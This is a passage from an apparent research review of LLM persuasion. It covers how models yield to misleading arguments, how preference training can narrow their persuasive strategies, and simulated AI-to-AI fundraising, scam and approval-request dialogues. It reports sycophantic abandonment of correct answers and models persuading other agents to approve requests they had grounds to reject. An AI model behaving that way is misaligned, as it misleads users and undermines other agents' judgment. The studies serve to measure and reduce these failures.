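| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 93% | 69% |

Both Claude models yielded far more often when the argument challenged something they had already said, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to sycophancy. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B yielded less often, as if stating a decision had anchored them to it. These cases have no agreed right answer, so changing sides is not necessarily an error. But the legal argument was equally good in both versions, and a judge who weighed only the argument would have responded the same way to both.

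A new answer shows a change of belief only if it holds up under both kinds of test and also affects related decisions. An experimenter could present the paragraph about the Danube once as a user's claim and once as an unsigned document, each time asking which country a barge reaches at the river's mouth. A listener that had merely repeated a phrase would probably still name Romania, on the Black Sea. One that was deferring to the user would name an Adriatic country only when the user made the claim. If the listener named an Adriatic country in both versions, it would at least be using the claim as a premise.

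Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) ran a partial version of such a test in *Persuade Me if You Can*. After a conversation, they gave the listener a multiple-choice question whose options included the true answer and the false one the persuader had argued for. In 64–78% of cases, depending on the model, the listener both reported agreement with the false claim and picked the false answer. Its stated agreement therefore usually carried over to a concrete choice. This does not rule out deference, since a listener trying to please the persuader could do the same.

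### Several turns of pressure

*Persuade Me if You Can* also shows how an answer changes during a conversation. Five models each served as listener against five persuaders, rating their agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 at each turn. The persuader sent four messages, and for most persuaders the first or second had the largest effect. The researchers then reminded the listener of the claim and asked for a final decision. Average agreement with false claims fell at this point, whichever model was the persuader.

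Bozdag and colleagues give two explanations for the drop. The listener may have gone along with the persuader during the conversation without adopting its view. Or a strong listener may have talked a weaker persuader out of the false claim, after which the two agreed on the truth and the listener kept reporting high agreement. In that case, the scores before the final decision would overstate the persuader's success.

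Some changes in a listening model's answers are random variation. When Llama-3.1-8B rated the same claims five more times, its most frequent rating matched its original one for only 16% of them, compared with 75% for Llama-3.3-70B. If a listener's ratings vary this much when nobody is arguing with it, a change after one conversation is weak evidence of persuasion.

Factual questions give a firmer starting point, because an experimenter can test whether the listener was right to change its mind. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built a test called DuET-PD on this idea. It uses multiple-choice questions from two existing collections: MMLU-Pro, which covers professional and academic subjects, and SALAD-Bench, which asks the model to choose a safe answer on topics such as misinformation and toxic language. The test has four steps:

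1. The listener answers a question with no outside influence.
2. If the answer is right, it receives a misleading message in favour of a plausible wrong one. If the answer is wrong, it receives a corrective message in favour of the right one.
3. The experimenter asks the original question again and leaves this check out of the conversation's record, so that the listener doesn't see it later.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the listener has read three messages.

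Every message opens by stating what "the correct answer" is. Some messages stop there, and others add one of six types of appeal, such as evidence, expert opinion or emotion. Tan and colleagues wrote the appeals in advance, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, so the persuader cannot respond to the listener's objections.

GPT-4o was the hardest model to persuade in the pairings of Ju and colleagues. It answered 55.85% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly at the start and 27.32% after three misleading messages. The second figure is a share of all the questions, including those GPT-4o missed from the start, although the paper describes it as the share of cases in which GPT-4o kept its correct answer. That share was 49%. Llama-3.1-8B kept 3% of its correct answers and finished with 1.25% of the questions right.

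Both models accepted valid corrections more often than misleading ones. GPT-4o changed 85% of its wrong MMLU-Pro answers when the messages argued for the right one, and Llama-3.1-8B changed 99%. But Llama also changed 97% of its answers when the messages argued for a wrong one, so the two-point difference is the only sign that it responded to reasons rather than simply agreeing.

On the safety questions, GPT-4o gave up only 12% of its right answers under misleading pressure, but it also accepted only 26% of valid corrections. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 94% of its right answers and accepted 72% of corrections, so it was more open to bad advice than to good. Five of the seven open models had this pattern.

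Adding an argument made little difference to the smaller models. Averaged over both sets of questions, the seven open models gave up 76% of their right answers when the misleading message only stated a wrong answer, and 74% when it also gave evidence. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, adding evidence raised the rate from 32% to 41%. These more capable models evidently responded to the content of the argument, which was false, so adding it made them easier to mislead.

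Some newer models gave up right answers more often than their predecessors. On the safety questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 94% of its right answers, compared with 81% for Llama-3-8B, and the Mistral and Qwen models showed similar increases. Tan and colleagues suspect that preference training made the later versions more agreeable, but they did not test this directly, and three pairs of small models are too few to establish a general trend.

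### Persuading and resisting are different skills

The evidence is mixed on whether models that argue well are also better at recognizing bad arguments. *Persuade Me if You Can* scores persuading and yielding separately. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally effective persuaders, yet GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to false claims. Resistance also depended on the topic. In long conversations about matters of opinion, GPT-4o yielded more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

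In *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026), one model plays a friendly fundraiser or salesperson and tries to get money from another, which plays a careful consumer who has just won $100 in a lottery. They talk for up to ten turns, and a third model records how much the consumer hands over. Eight models played one another in both roles, for 280 games in total. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first at obtaining money and fifth at keeping it. GPT-5.2 had the reverse ranking, and gave away only 4% on average.

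The researchers rated each role with a version of Elo, the system that ranks chess players. Every model had a higher rating for resistance than for persuasion, by 216 points on average, which Sakhawat and Sadab interpret as a general advantage for the defender. Most of this gap follows from the scoring. All ratings start at 1,500, and a persuader holds its rating against an equally rated listener only if it takes half the money. On the usual Elo scale, the share that a persuader should expect to take is

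$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_V - R_C)/400}}$$

where *R*ᵥ is the listener's resistance rating and *R*꜀ is the persuader's rating. A gap of 216 points gives an expected share of 22%. The persuaders actually took about 20% on average, so the gap largely restates that they took well under half. A consumer with instructions to be generous would have narrowed it without any change in the models' abilities.

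The correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings is too uncertain to show that persuasion and resistance are independent, as the researchers suggest they are. With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so the data fit a strong positive relationship about as well as none. Individual reversals, such as DeepSeek's, are still a good reason to measure both abilities.

In the conversations, consumers who asked for proof or credentials tended to keep more of their money (a correlation of 0.38 with successful defence), while those who flatly refused tended to keep slightly less (−0.14). Sakhawat and Sadab suggest that a refusal prompts another argument, whereas a request for proof delays the decision. The direction of cause is uncertain, because consumers under heavy pressure have more occasion to refuse. Asking for proof is also less useful if the fundraiser makes up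 the answer, such as a registration number for an invented charity.

### Apparent resistance in newer models

Recent listening models still yield to persuasion, though much depends on the pair of models and the task. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model could persuade another to approve a request that the listener had grounds to reject. The listeners were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini. Across three such settings, persuasion significantly raised approval in 29 of the 50 testable combinations of models and setting, lowered it in one, and had no statistically clear effect in the other 20.

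Those 20 results do not prove that the listeners were immune, because the test of each combination could reliably detect only effects of about 13 to 25 percentage points or more. Another bias could inflate the estimates. The persuaders could continue after a rejection, while the comparison conversations ended at the listener's first decision, so some of the extra approvals may have come from the additional chances. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates combine the effects of persuasion and the additional chances.

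A listener can also look resistant because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. In their main experiment, Suttle and Lillis gave each model arguments from both sides of a case, written by advocates of differing skill, and measured how far the better advocate's share of wins rose above 50%. GPT-5-nano, set to use minimal reasoning, had one of the lowest scores of the 20 model set-ups, so the advocates' skill hardly seemed to affect it. But when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the model changed its decision in 58% of trials, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. When given an argument from only one side, it changed its original decision in 82% of trials.

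Like GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely changed its decision when it heard one side, but it was much less affected by the order, which changed 11% of its decisions when reversed. This suggests that Gemini was relying on its own judgement, while GPT-5-nano seems to have been guessing.

Studies disagree about whether earlier or later text has the advantage. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models consistently favoured earlier evidence when parts of their context conflicted. In the ConflictBank experiments, larger models favoured later evidence. Among the legal set-ups, three significantly favoured the first party and five the second. Experiments that present two arguments should therefore run each trial in both orders.

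### Training a listener to resist and to accept

The simplest way to make a listening model more careful is to instruct it to be, but the effect has varied between studies. Tan and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to consider all evidence, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by information that might be wrong. On MMLU-Pro, it still gave up 95% of its right answers, compared with 97% without the instruction. A more specific instruction may help more. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports a clear fall in persuasion across several models after they were told to evaluate the message's logic and evidence and to identify unsupported claims. The two studies used different models and tests, so the wording of the instruction may not fully explain the difference.

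Tan and colleagues then tried preference training with DPO. They took conversations from half of their questions and had GPT-4o-mini write an ideal reply to each persuasive message. For a misleading message, the ideal reply was a refutation. In the training pairs, they marked the ideal reply as preferred over Llama's original one. In further pairs, they marked the right answer as preferred when the question came up again.

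One version of the training used only misleading messages. It made Llama highly resistant, but the model also stopped accepting valid corrections, much as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had seen. This happened because every challenge in the training conversations was wrong, so the model could get the preferred outcome every time by rejecting all challenges without assessing them.

The second version, Holistic DPO, adds corrective messages, with agreement as the ideal reply. A rule of rejecting everything now fails on the corrections, and a rule of accepting everything fails on the misleading messages. To do well on both, the model has to pick up on something that distinguishes them. After three messages on the held-out questions, the results were as follows:

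| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro: right answers given up | MMLU-Pro: corrections accepted | Safety: right answers given up | Safety: corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Instruction to be cautious | 95% | 99% | 81% | 87% |
| DPO on misleading messages only | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Holistic DPO | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

A simple measure of discernment is the average of the share of right answers a model keeps and the share of corrections it accepts. As in the test by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, a model that always holds firm or always gives way scores 50%. On the safety questions, the original model scores 39%, the one trained only to resist 50%, and the one trained with Holistic DPO 78%. On MMLU-Pro, they score 51%, 54% and 58%, respectively.

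The study's main result is that Holistic DPO raised accuracy on safety questions after misleading messages from 4.21% to 76.54%. Part of this gain came from higher starting accuracy rather than resistance to persuasion, because the training also raised the model's accuracy before any message from 72% to 89%. If the model had still started at 72% and kept the same proportion of its right answers, it would have finished at about 62%, which is still a very large improvement but about 15 points lower.

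On MMLU-Pro, accuracy after misleading messages rose only from 1.25% to 9.93%. This is probably because wrong answers are easier to recognize in the safety questions, where they often recommend something harmful, and a model can learn to notice this whatever the topic. In a question about law or chemistry, a false claim and a valid correction may look alike, since both open with the same assertion and GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the appeals for both. To tell them apart, the listener has to know the subject or work out the answer. Llama-3.1-8B got only 37% of these questions right before any persuasion, and Holistic DPO raised that only to 38%.

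## How narrow the persuaders' choice of strategies is

To see how repetitive persuaders are, Ju and colleagues had GPT-4o label the 1,919 messages that each of their four models had written without instructions about strategy. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of the eleven strategies and, for one message at a time, asked it to name the one strategy the message used, or to answer "No Strategy" or "Other".

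| Label (% of messages) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality | 70.7 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 19.1 |
| Flattery | 11.1 | 26.1 | 29.5 | 12.0 |
| Framing | 3.2 | 9.3 | 11.9 | 28.8 |
| Authority | 6.2 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| Fluency | 1.7 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| Affective forecasting | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| The other five strategies together | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
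| No Strategy | 1.6 | 24.0 | 9.6 | 7.1 |
| Other | 0.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 11.4 |

Flattery here means praising the listener's judgement or taste, and framing means presenting the claim through losses, feelings or morals instead of neutral facts. Fluency means using rhythmic, memorable wording. Affective forecasting means suggesting how the listener will feel after accepting or rejecting the claim. The five rare strategies are giving many shallow arguments, appealing to what most people think, telling the listener not to trust other sources, restating the key point, and presenting the information as scarce or exclusive.

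Llama relied on argument quality in 70.7% of its messages. No other model used any single strategy in as many as 30% of its messages. Qwen and Falcon used flattery most often, while GPT-4o used framing most often. The judge recognized no strategy in nearly a quarter of Qwen's messages.

### The effective number of strategies

A single figure for concentration makes the models easier to compare. If *p*ᵢ is the share of a model's messages with label *i*, then

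$$\text{effective number of strategies} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two messages picked at random have the same label. A persuader that always used one strategy would score 1, and one that spread its messages evenly over all 13 labels would score 13. Ecologists use the same formula to measure the effective number of species in a habitat.

For Llama, the two largest terms are 0.707² = 0.500 and 0.111² = 0.012. All 13 terms sum to about 0.519, so the effective number is 1/0.519, or 1.9. Llama's messages are about as concentrated as if they were split evenly between two strategies. The same calculation gives 5.7 for Qwen, 5.9 for Falcon and 6.1 for GPT-4o.

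"No Strategy" is not really a strategy, and "Other" may cover several. Without these two labels, the effective number of strategies is 1.8 for Llama, 4.5 for Qwen, 4.7 for Falcon and 4.5 for GPT-4o, out of a possible 11. With or without them, it is mainly Llama that relies heavily on very few strategies. The other three models are narrow in a weaker sense, because they also rarely used the five strategies that Llama neglected. Ju and colleagues did not ask people to argue for the same claims, so it is hard to judge whether four or five effective strategies is a small number.

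### One label from one judge

The labels are a much larger source of uncertainty than sampling error. Ju and colleagues used GPT-4o as the only judge, so it classified its own messages as well as those of the other models, and they report no check against human labels.

Some of the strategy descriptions that GPT-4o received also overlap. Argument quality and authority both call for "strong and logical reasoning", but authority adds references to credible-sounding studies or institutions. A carefully reasoned paragraph that cites an invented institute fits both descriptions, but GPT-4o has to pick one. If it tends to pick argument quality, a persuader that regularly combines the two strategies will appear to use only argument quality.

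If a different judge had labelled half of Llama's argument-quality messages as authority, its effective number of strategies would have been 3.2 instead of 1.9, still clearly below the other three models. It is therefore more certain that Llama is the most concentrated persuader than that the 70.7% figure is accurate.

The flattery counts may be too high because the judge's description of flattery ends with the persuader introducing false information, which every persuader in this test had to do. GPT-4o may therefore have applied the label to messages that contained only mild praise.

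The labels also don't distinguish arguments for the false claim from corrections of it, so some of the 1,357 Llama messages labeled as argument quality may have argued for the truth. But open refusals were probably rare, because a refusal uses no persuasive technique and the judge chose "No Strategy" for only 30 of Llama's messages.

Later studies let one message have several labels. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had a judge model mark which of 42 strategies occurred anywhere in a dialogue. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses only three categories (appeals to reason, emotion and credibility) and marks each as present or absent. Its judge, GPT-5.1, was not among the models tested, and the researchers compared its labels with those of people and of another model. In both studies, a strategy's share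 shows how common it is, even when it appears alongside others, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

### Favourite techniques in everyday conversation

Models also have favourite techniques when nobody asks them to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, turned 40 popular Reddit posts into opening questions about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. They then simulated 6,000 conversations. In each, one model played the user in one of 15 reply styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts, and Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3 answered. The researchers told the answering model to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it only minimal instructions in the rest.

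A judge model marked which of 40 persuasive techniques it found in each reply. In the conversations without an instruction to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one. Logical appeal appeared in 68.9% of replies, and the next most common technique, framing, in 34.3%. The use of evidence was also among the six most common techniques. Five of the 40 never appeared.

The mix of techniques changed with the topic. Logical appeal appeared in 76–82% of replies about marketing, politics and explanations, but it was much less common in conversations about mental health, where encouragement was the most common technique (53.1%, compared with 19.6% overall). The user's style of reply made much less difference. Models more often complimented users who told anecdotes (up 16 percentage points) and more often gave evidence to those who asked about facts (up 12 points), but logical appeal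 was the most common technique for all 15 styles.

The models adapted their strategies more to the subject than to the listener, even though a persuader learns most about what might work from the listener's replies. However, the users were simulated, and real people might differ from one another more than 15 styles played by one model do.

Human replies to the same Reddit posts differed. Of 372 highly rated comments, 63.4% contained at least one of the techniques and 22.6% contained a logical appeal. People more often appealed to negative emotions or offered their own experience. Length probably explains some of this difference, since longer replies have more room for techniques. But only about 36% (22.6/63.4) of the human comments with at least one technique used a logical appeal, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

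When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, the two techniques the models already used most became more common. Logical appeal rose to 77.4% of replies, and framing rose by 18 percentage points. Prompts for the user to reflect, which had also been among the most common techniques, fell to 3.7%. This is some evidence that the heavy reliance on a few strategies in adversarial tests is an exaggerated form of how models normally write.

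The label "logical appeal" is so broad that almost any clear explanation of how something works might qualify. Two people who labelled a sample of 53 model replies agreed well overall (a kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but less well when each technique counted equally (0.60), so the figures for rare techniques are less reliable. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the five models under study.

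A few techniques also dominated in other settings, but which ones depended on the task. *ElecTwit* (2026) simulated 11 elections on a social media platform where models played voters and candidates. Among 125,254 labels, appeals to credibility, emotion and logic were by far the most common, although most techniques appeared at least occasionally. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) studied agents that ask for donations. In both Japanese and English, the agents often used emotional appeals and the foot-in-the-door technique, which starts with a small request and builds up to a larger one.

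### Different models, the same arguments

Counting strategies leaves out what the messages argue. Two persuaders can both appeal to logic but give quite different reasons, or give the same reason in different styles. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how varied the arguments themselves are. They collected 1,039 short essays that contributors wrote for 195 New York Times debates, and 448 longer responses from 61 Boston Review forums. They put the same questions to five models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7.

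Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted each essay's main argument and judged how much each pair of arguments in a debate overlapped. An argument counts as unique if no other in its group makes substantially the same point. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers compared groups at an equal sample size *m*, which was at most five for main arguments. For a group *G* of |*G*| arguments, where *k*ᵢ is the number of others that match argument *i*, the expected share of unique arguments is

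$$U_m(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} \frac{\binom{|G|-1-k_i}{m-1}}{\binom{|G|-1}{m-1}}$$

The fraction inside the sum is the chance that a random sample containing argument *i* contains none of its matches. Suppose nine people write about a question and only two make the same point. In a sample of five, any of the other seven arguments that is drawn is always unique. If one of the matching two is drawn, it has a 50% chance of being unique, because its partner is among the four others drawn half the time. The expected share of unique arguments is (7 + 2 × 0.5)/9, or 89%.

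In the New York Times debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the longer Boston Review responses, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others discussed hand washing, cultural differences or the religious meaning of purification.

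The 3.4% figure measures agreement between models from different companies, not how often a single model repeats itself. Kim and colleagues sampled several essays from each model, chose one representative main argument for each model, and compared the five. Choosing a representative may have removed a model's more unusual arguments, whereas every human writer counted individually. The human writers were also probably more varied than the general public, since editors had invited them to contribute to a debate.

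Memorized debates do not seem to explain the result. In the six most recent Boston Review forums, some of which appeared after the models' training data ended, 84.0% of human arguments and 35.6% of the models' arguments were unique. The judge was fairly reliable. On 100 pairs of arguments, it agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time about whether the pair substantially overlapped.

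Models can produce more variety when asked. In a second condition, the researchers asked each model to write as many essays as there were human writers, all at once, with central claims as different as possible. The share of unique arguments within each set ranged from 45% for GPT-5.5 to 82% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 58%. DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matched the human writers at 63%, and Gemini exceeded them.

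These varied arguments only partly overlapped with the human arguments. A typical model's set covered about half of the distinct human arguments in a debate, and all five sets combined covered 73.9%. The combined sets included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those made by one person. Between 40% and 52% of each model's varied arguments matched nothing that the human writers had said. The study did not measure quality, so these arguments are not necessarily worse. A debate with five or six contributors leaves many reasonable points unmade.

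The models also chose similar supporting reasons. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Asking for variety raised the models' share to 22.9%. When the researchers instead gave a model a different human writer's main argument, background and tone each time, an average of 18.4% of its supporting reasons were unique. People more often used a specific case, such as a particular hurricane, while the models tended to cite unnamed research or a general principle.

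This sameness appears across several models arguing about one question, whereas Ju and colleagues counted sameness in one model arguing for many claims. Sameness across models would matter most to a listener who hears from several persuaders, because a second model adds little if it offers the same main argument as the first.

### Repetition within a dialogue

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models play both scammer and intended victim in 18,648 fictional dialogues of up to ten turns, in English and Chinese. They grouped the scammers' messages into ten families of strategies and did the same for the victims' responses.

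The dialogues followed a recurring pattern. Scammers claimed authority, created urgency or exaggerated a risk, and kept the conversation going by building rapport or asking for small commitments. Victims asked for independent verification, delayed, or refused to continue on the scammer's preferred channel. They tended to match their response to the kind of pressure, delaying when scammers created urgency and asking for verification when scammers claimed authority. Scammers reached their goal in only 4–5% of dialogues. Dialogues that ended with neither success nor detection lasted more than nine turns on average.

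The strategies still varied somewhat by language. Urgency appeared in 78% of the English dialogues but only 51% of the Chinese ones, and victims responded differently to the same pressure in the two languages. Part of the regularity probably came from the instructions, because Yuan and colleagues based each scammer's prompt on one of ten common types of fraud and its usual course. They also left out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused from the first turn.

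These results show which strategies recur across dialogues. They don't show how often a scammer uses the same kind of pressure twice in a row, because Yuan and colleagues calculated how likely a victim's response was to follow a given kind of pressure.

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, did make that second calculation, although for emotional support rather than persuasion. They trained classifiers to detect ten tactics, such as giving advice, asking questions and validating feelings, and applied them to each supporter's consecutive turns. Their measure, called stickiness, is the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the next:

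$$\text{stickiness}(T) = P(T \text{ in turn } t \mid T \text{ in turn } t-1)$$

Stickiness, averaged over tactics, was 0.50–0.56 for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, and 0.27 for human supporters. These are old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

A model can have a high value just because it uses a tactic often, even if it has no tendency to repeat its previous turn. The models gave advice in 64–89% of their turns, and a model that gave advice in a random 75% of turns would follow advice with more advice 75% of the time. To separate frequent use from repetition, Zhan and colleagues also calculated how often a tactic appeared after a turn that had not used it. The previous turn made a large difference for the models but little for people, so the models' repetition went beyond frequent use of certain tactics. Some of the difference could still come from the conversations, since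 a person with a practical problem may need advice throughout.

Comparing the wording of consecutive turns would have missed much of this repetition, because a supporter can use the same tactic twice in a row, such as giving advice, in quite different words. The models reused more pairs of adjacent words than people did (9–12% against 2%), but consecutive turns scored about the same on BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning (0.86 for the models and 0.87 for people).

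Comparing the wording of messages is still useful for finding the crudest kind of repetition. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) trained small persuaders by rewarding them for changing a listener's opinion. In one persuader trained without help in anticipating the listener's objections, up to 12% of the eight-word sequences in consecutive turns overlapped. Two independently written paragraphs would rarely share even one such sequence, so this persuader was partly copying its previous message.

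Such repetition may not make a persuader look less effective. In the six-turn debates of Ψ-Bench, Han and colleagues found that smaller persuaders' repeated arguments lowered the judge's scores for conversation quality and adaptation to the listener, but did not always lower the score for their effect on the listener.

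## Why persuaders fall back on the same strategies

When choosing their own strategies, all four of the 2025 persuaders neglected the same five, and Llama-3.1-8B relied mainly on one. Ju and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Research on repetition in language models suggests four other explanations: preference training that rewards typical text, a persuader that doesn't work out what its listener thinks, the influence of its own earlier turns, and a test that gives it no reason to vary its strategies. Several of these could operate together, but they lead to different predictions, and experimenters have changed some of the suspected causes directly.

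### Safety training

Developers train models not to deceive or manipulate people. Ju and colleagues claim that when a model has to argue for a falsehood, this training keeps it to cautious, reasoned prose by making other kinds of persuasion less likely. They do not test this claim, and the best evidence for it in their data is that Llama relies heavily on argument quality.

If the account is right, the most manipulative strategies should be the rarest, but the data support this only in part. Telling the listener to distrust other sources is probably the most manipulative of the eleven, and the four models used it in only 2 of their 7,676 messages. But they restated the key point in only 19, though doing so is harmless. Qwen and Falcon both used flattery most, which is hardly a cautious choice. Llama could also write in styles it normally avoided. It made information seem scarce in only 8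 of its 1,919 messages when it chose its own strategy, yet it succeeded more often than usual when Ju and colleagues told it to use scarcity.

Models write more cautiously than people. In debates with two clear sides, Kim and colleagues found that 76.1% of human essays took a strong position, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. When the researchers asked for essays that differed as much as possible, the models produced many more distinct arguments, but the share of essays with a strong position rose only to 66.4%. Models can therefore vary their arguments much more while remaining almost as cautious.

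Safety training can stop a model from persuading at all, which is different from narrowing its choice of strategies. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone abliteration, a procedure that reduces a model's tendency to refuse. It still refused an instruction to make text more persuasive, with replies such as "I can't help with this kind of request." It complied only after the researchers had trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories.

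An experimenter could use the abliterated model to test directly whether safety training makes Llama rely so heavily on argument quality. The abliterated model and the original Llama would argue for the same false claims, and the experimenter would remove any refusals and corrections, then label the strategies in the remaining messages. If both models used argument quality equally often, safety training would be an unlikely cause.

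### Preference training and typical text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that preference training amplifies it. Their argument starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. They treat the base model's probability for a reply as a measure of how typical the reply is. If *x* is the request and *y* the reply, the reward that people's preferences imply is

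$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where *r*ₜᵣᵤₑ is how well the reply does its job, π_ref is the base model's probability, and α is the strength of the bias. (The paper adds a noise term, which makes no difference to the result.)

Preference training looks for a model that earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model. A number β sets the penalty for moving away. The best solution is known: multiply each reply's base probability by exp(*r*/β). When *r* contains the bias term, this factor includes exp(α log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The trained model's probabilities are then

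$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 widens the gaps between them.

Suppose the persuader in the Danube trial could write only two messages, a reasoned one with evidence and one that presents the information as exclusive. They are equally good, and the base model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. After training, the odds are 1.5 raised to the power γ. With β at 0.1, the results are:

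| Bias (α) | γ | Share of the reasoned message | Effective number of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 69% | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 84% | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 98% | 1.0 |

A weak bias can have a large effect because only its size relative to β matters. The bias works as a tiebreaker, so a rarer strategy can still be favored if its true reward is sufficiently higher. At γ = 4, the exclusive message would become equally likely if its true reward were higher by βγ log 1.5, or about 0.16.

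The formula applies to whole messages, and the same strategy can be worded in many ways. Suppose one strategy has 60% of the base probability, spread over sixty messages at 1% each, while a more formulaic strategy has ten messages at 4% each. At γ = 2, the formulaic strategy's share rises from 40% to 73%. Sharpening can therefore favour a strategy that was not the most common at first, if its messages vary little.

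Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of replies with equal correctness ratings, people rated the more typical reply as more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula because they depend on the rating scale and on the average probability per token. They may also be too high, because a clearly written reply is probably both more typical and more useful, and matching replies on correctness does not remove differences in clarity.

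Automatic evaluators seem to share the bias. Kim and colleagues gave six of them pairs of essays, one making an argument that other writers had also made and the other making a unique argument. Three were reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences and then use in preference training. All six favoured the shared argument, in 59–75% of debates when people had written the essays and in 62–72% when models had. Eleven of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant.

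In all 140 debates, two general-purpose reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM, also preferred a model's essay to a human essay with an equivalent main argument. The reward model for creative writing showed no clear preference. A developer who trained a model with either general-purpose reward model would reward common arguments and the usual way models develop them. Kim and colleagues did not train a model this way, so their evidence is correlational. Common arguments may also be better on average, since an evaluator that scored only argument quality preferred them too.

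### Which training stage narrows the output

If typicality bias is at work, a model's output should become less varied during preference training. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked models each question ten times and counted how often all ten answers were essentially the same. In the Zephyr family, this happened on 0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% after instruction tuning and 4.0% after preference training with DPO. Liu concludes that DPO is the cause. The effect is small, though, and in the Tulu 3 family the share after preference training was only 0.5%.

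In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that the stage at which a model's outputs lose variety depends on its training data. They compared two versions of Olmo 3, an open family of models, on 15 tasks. One version was trained on the written reasoning of two other models. Instruction tuning removed 62% of its base model's variety in meaning, and DPO removed another 4%. The other version was trained on more varied sources and lost 38% and 23% at the same stages. Both finished with little more than a third of the original variety. Models that skipped both stages and were trained only with automatically checked rewards kept 93%.

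The wording of the replies did not narrow in the same way. In creative writing, one version's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A persuader would show the same pattern if it invented a new expert for every claim but always appealed to authority.

The tendency may begin before either stage. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the topics they later tested or used the images that models favour for those topics. When they asked for 100 metaphors on each of five topics, the model had a clear favourite image for each of four topics. It usually described time as a river, for example.

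Fortier and colleagues added one new metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used an image the model already favoured, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. The model did not pick up an unlikely image, such as time as a sandwich, from a single copy, but it did learn the sandwich after five to seven copies. Because the researchers controlled the training examples, this is causal evidence that training amplifies existing preferences much more easily than it creates new ones. It is less clear where those preferences come from, since how often an image occurred in the base model's training text could not predict them by itself.

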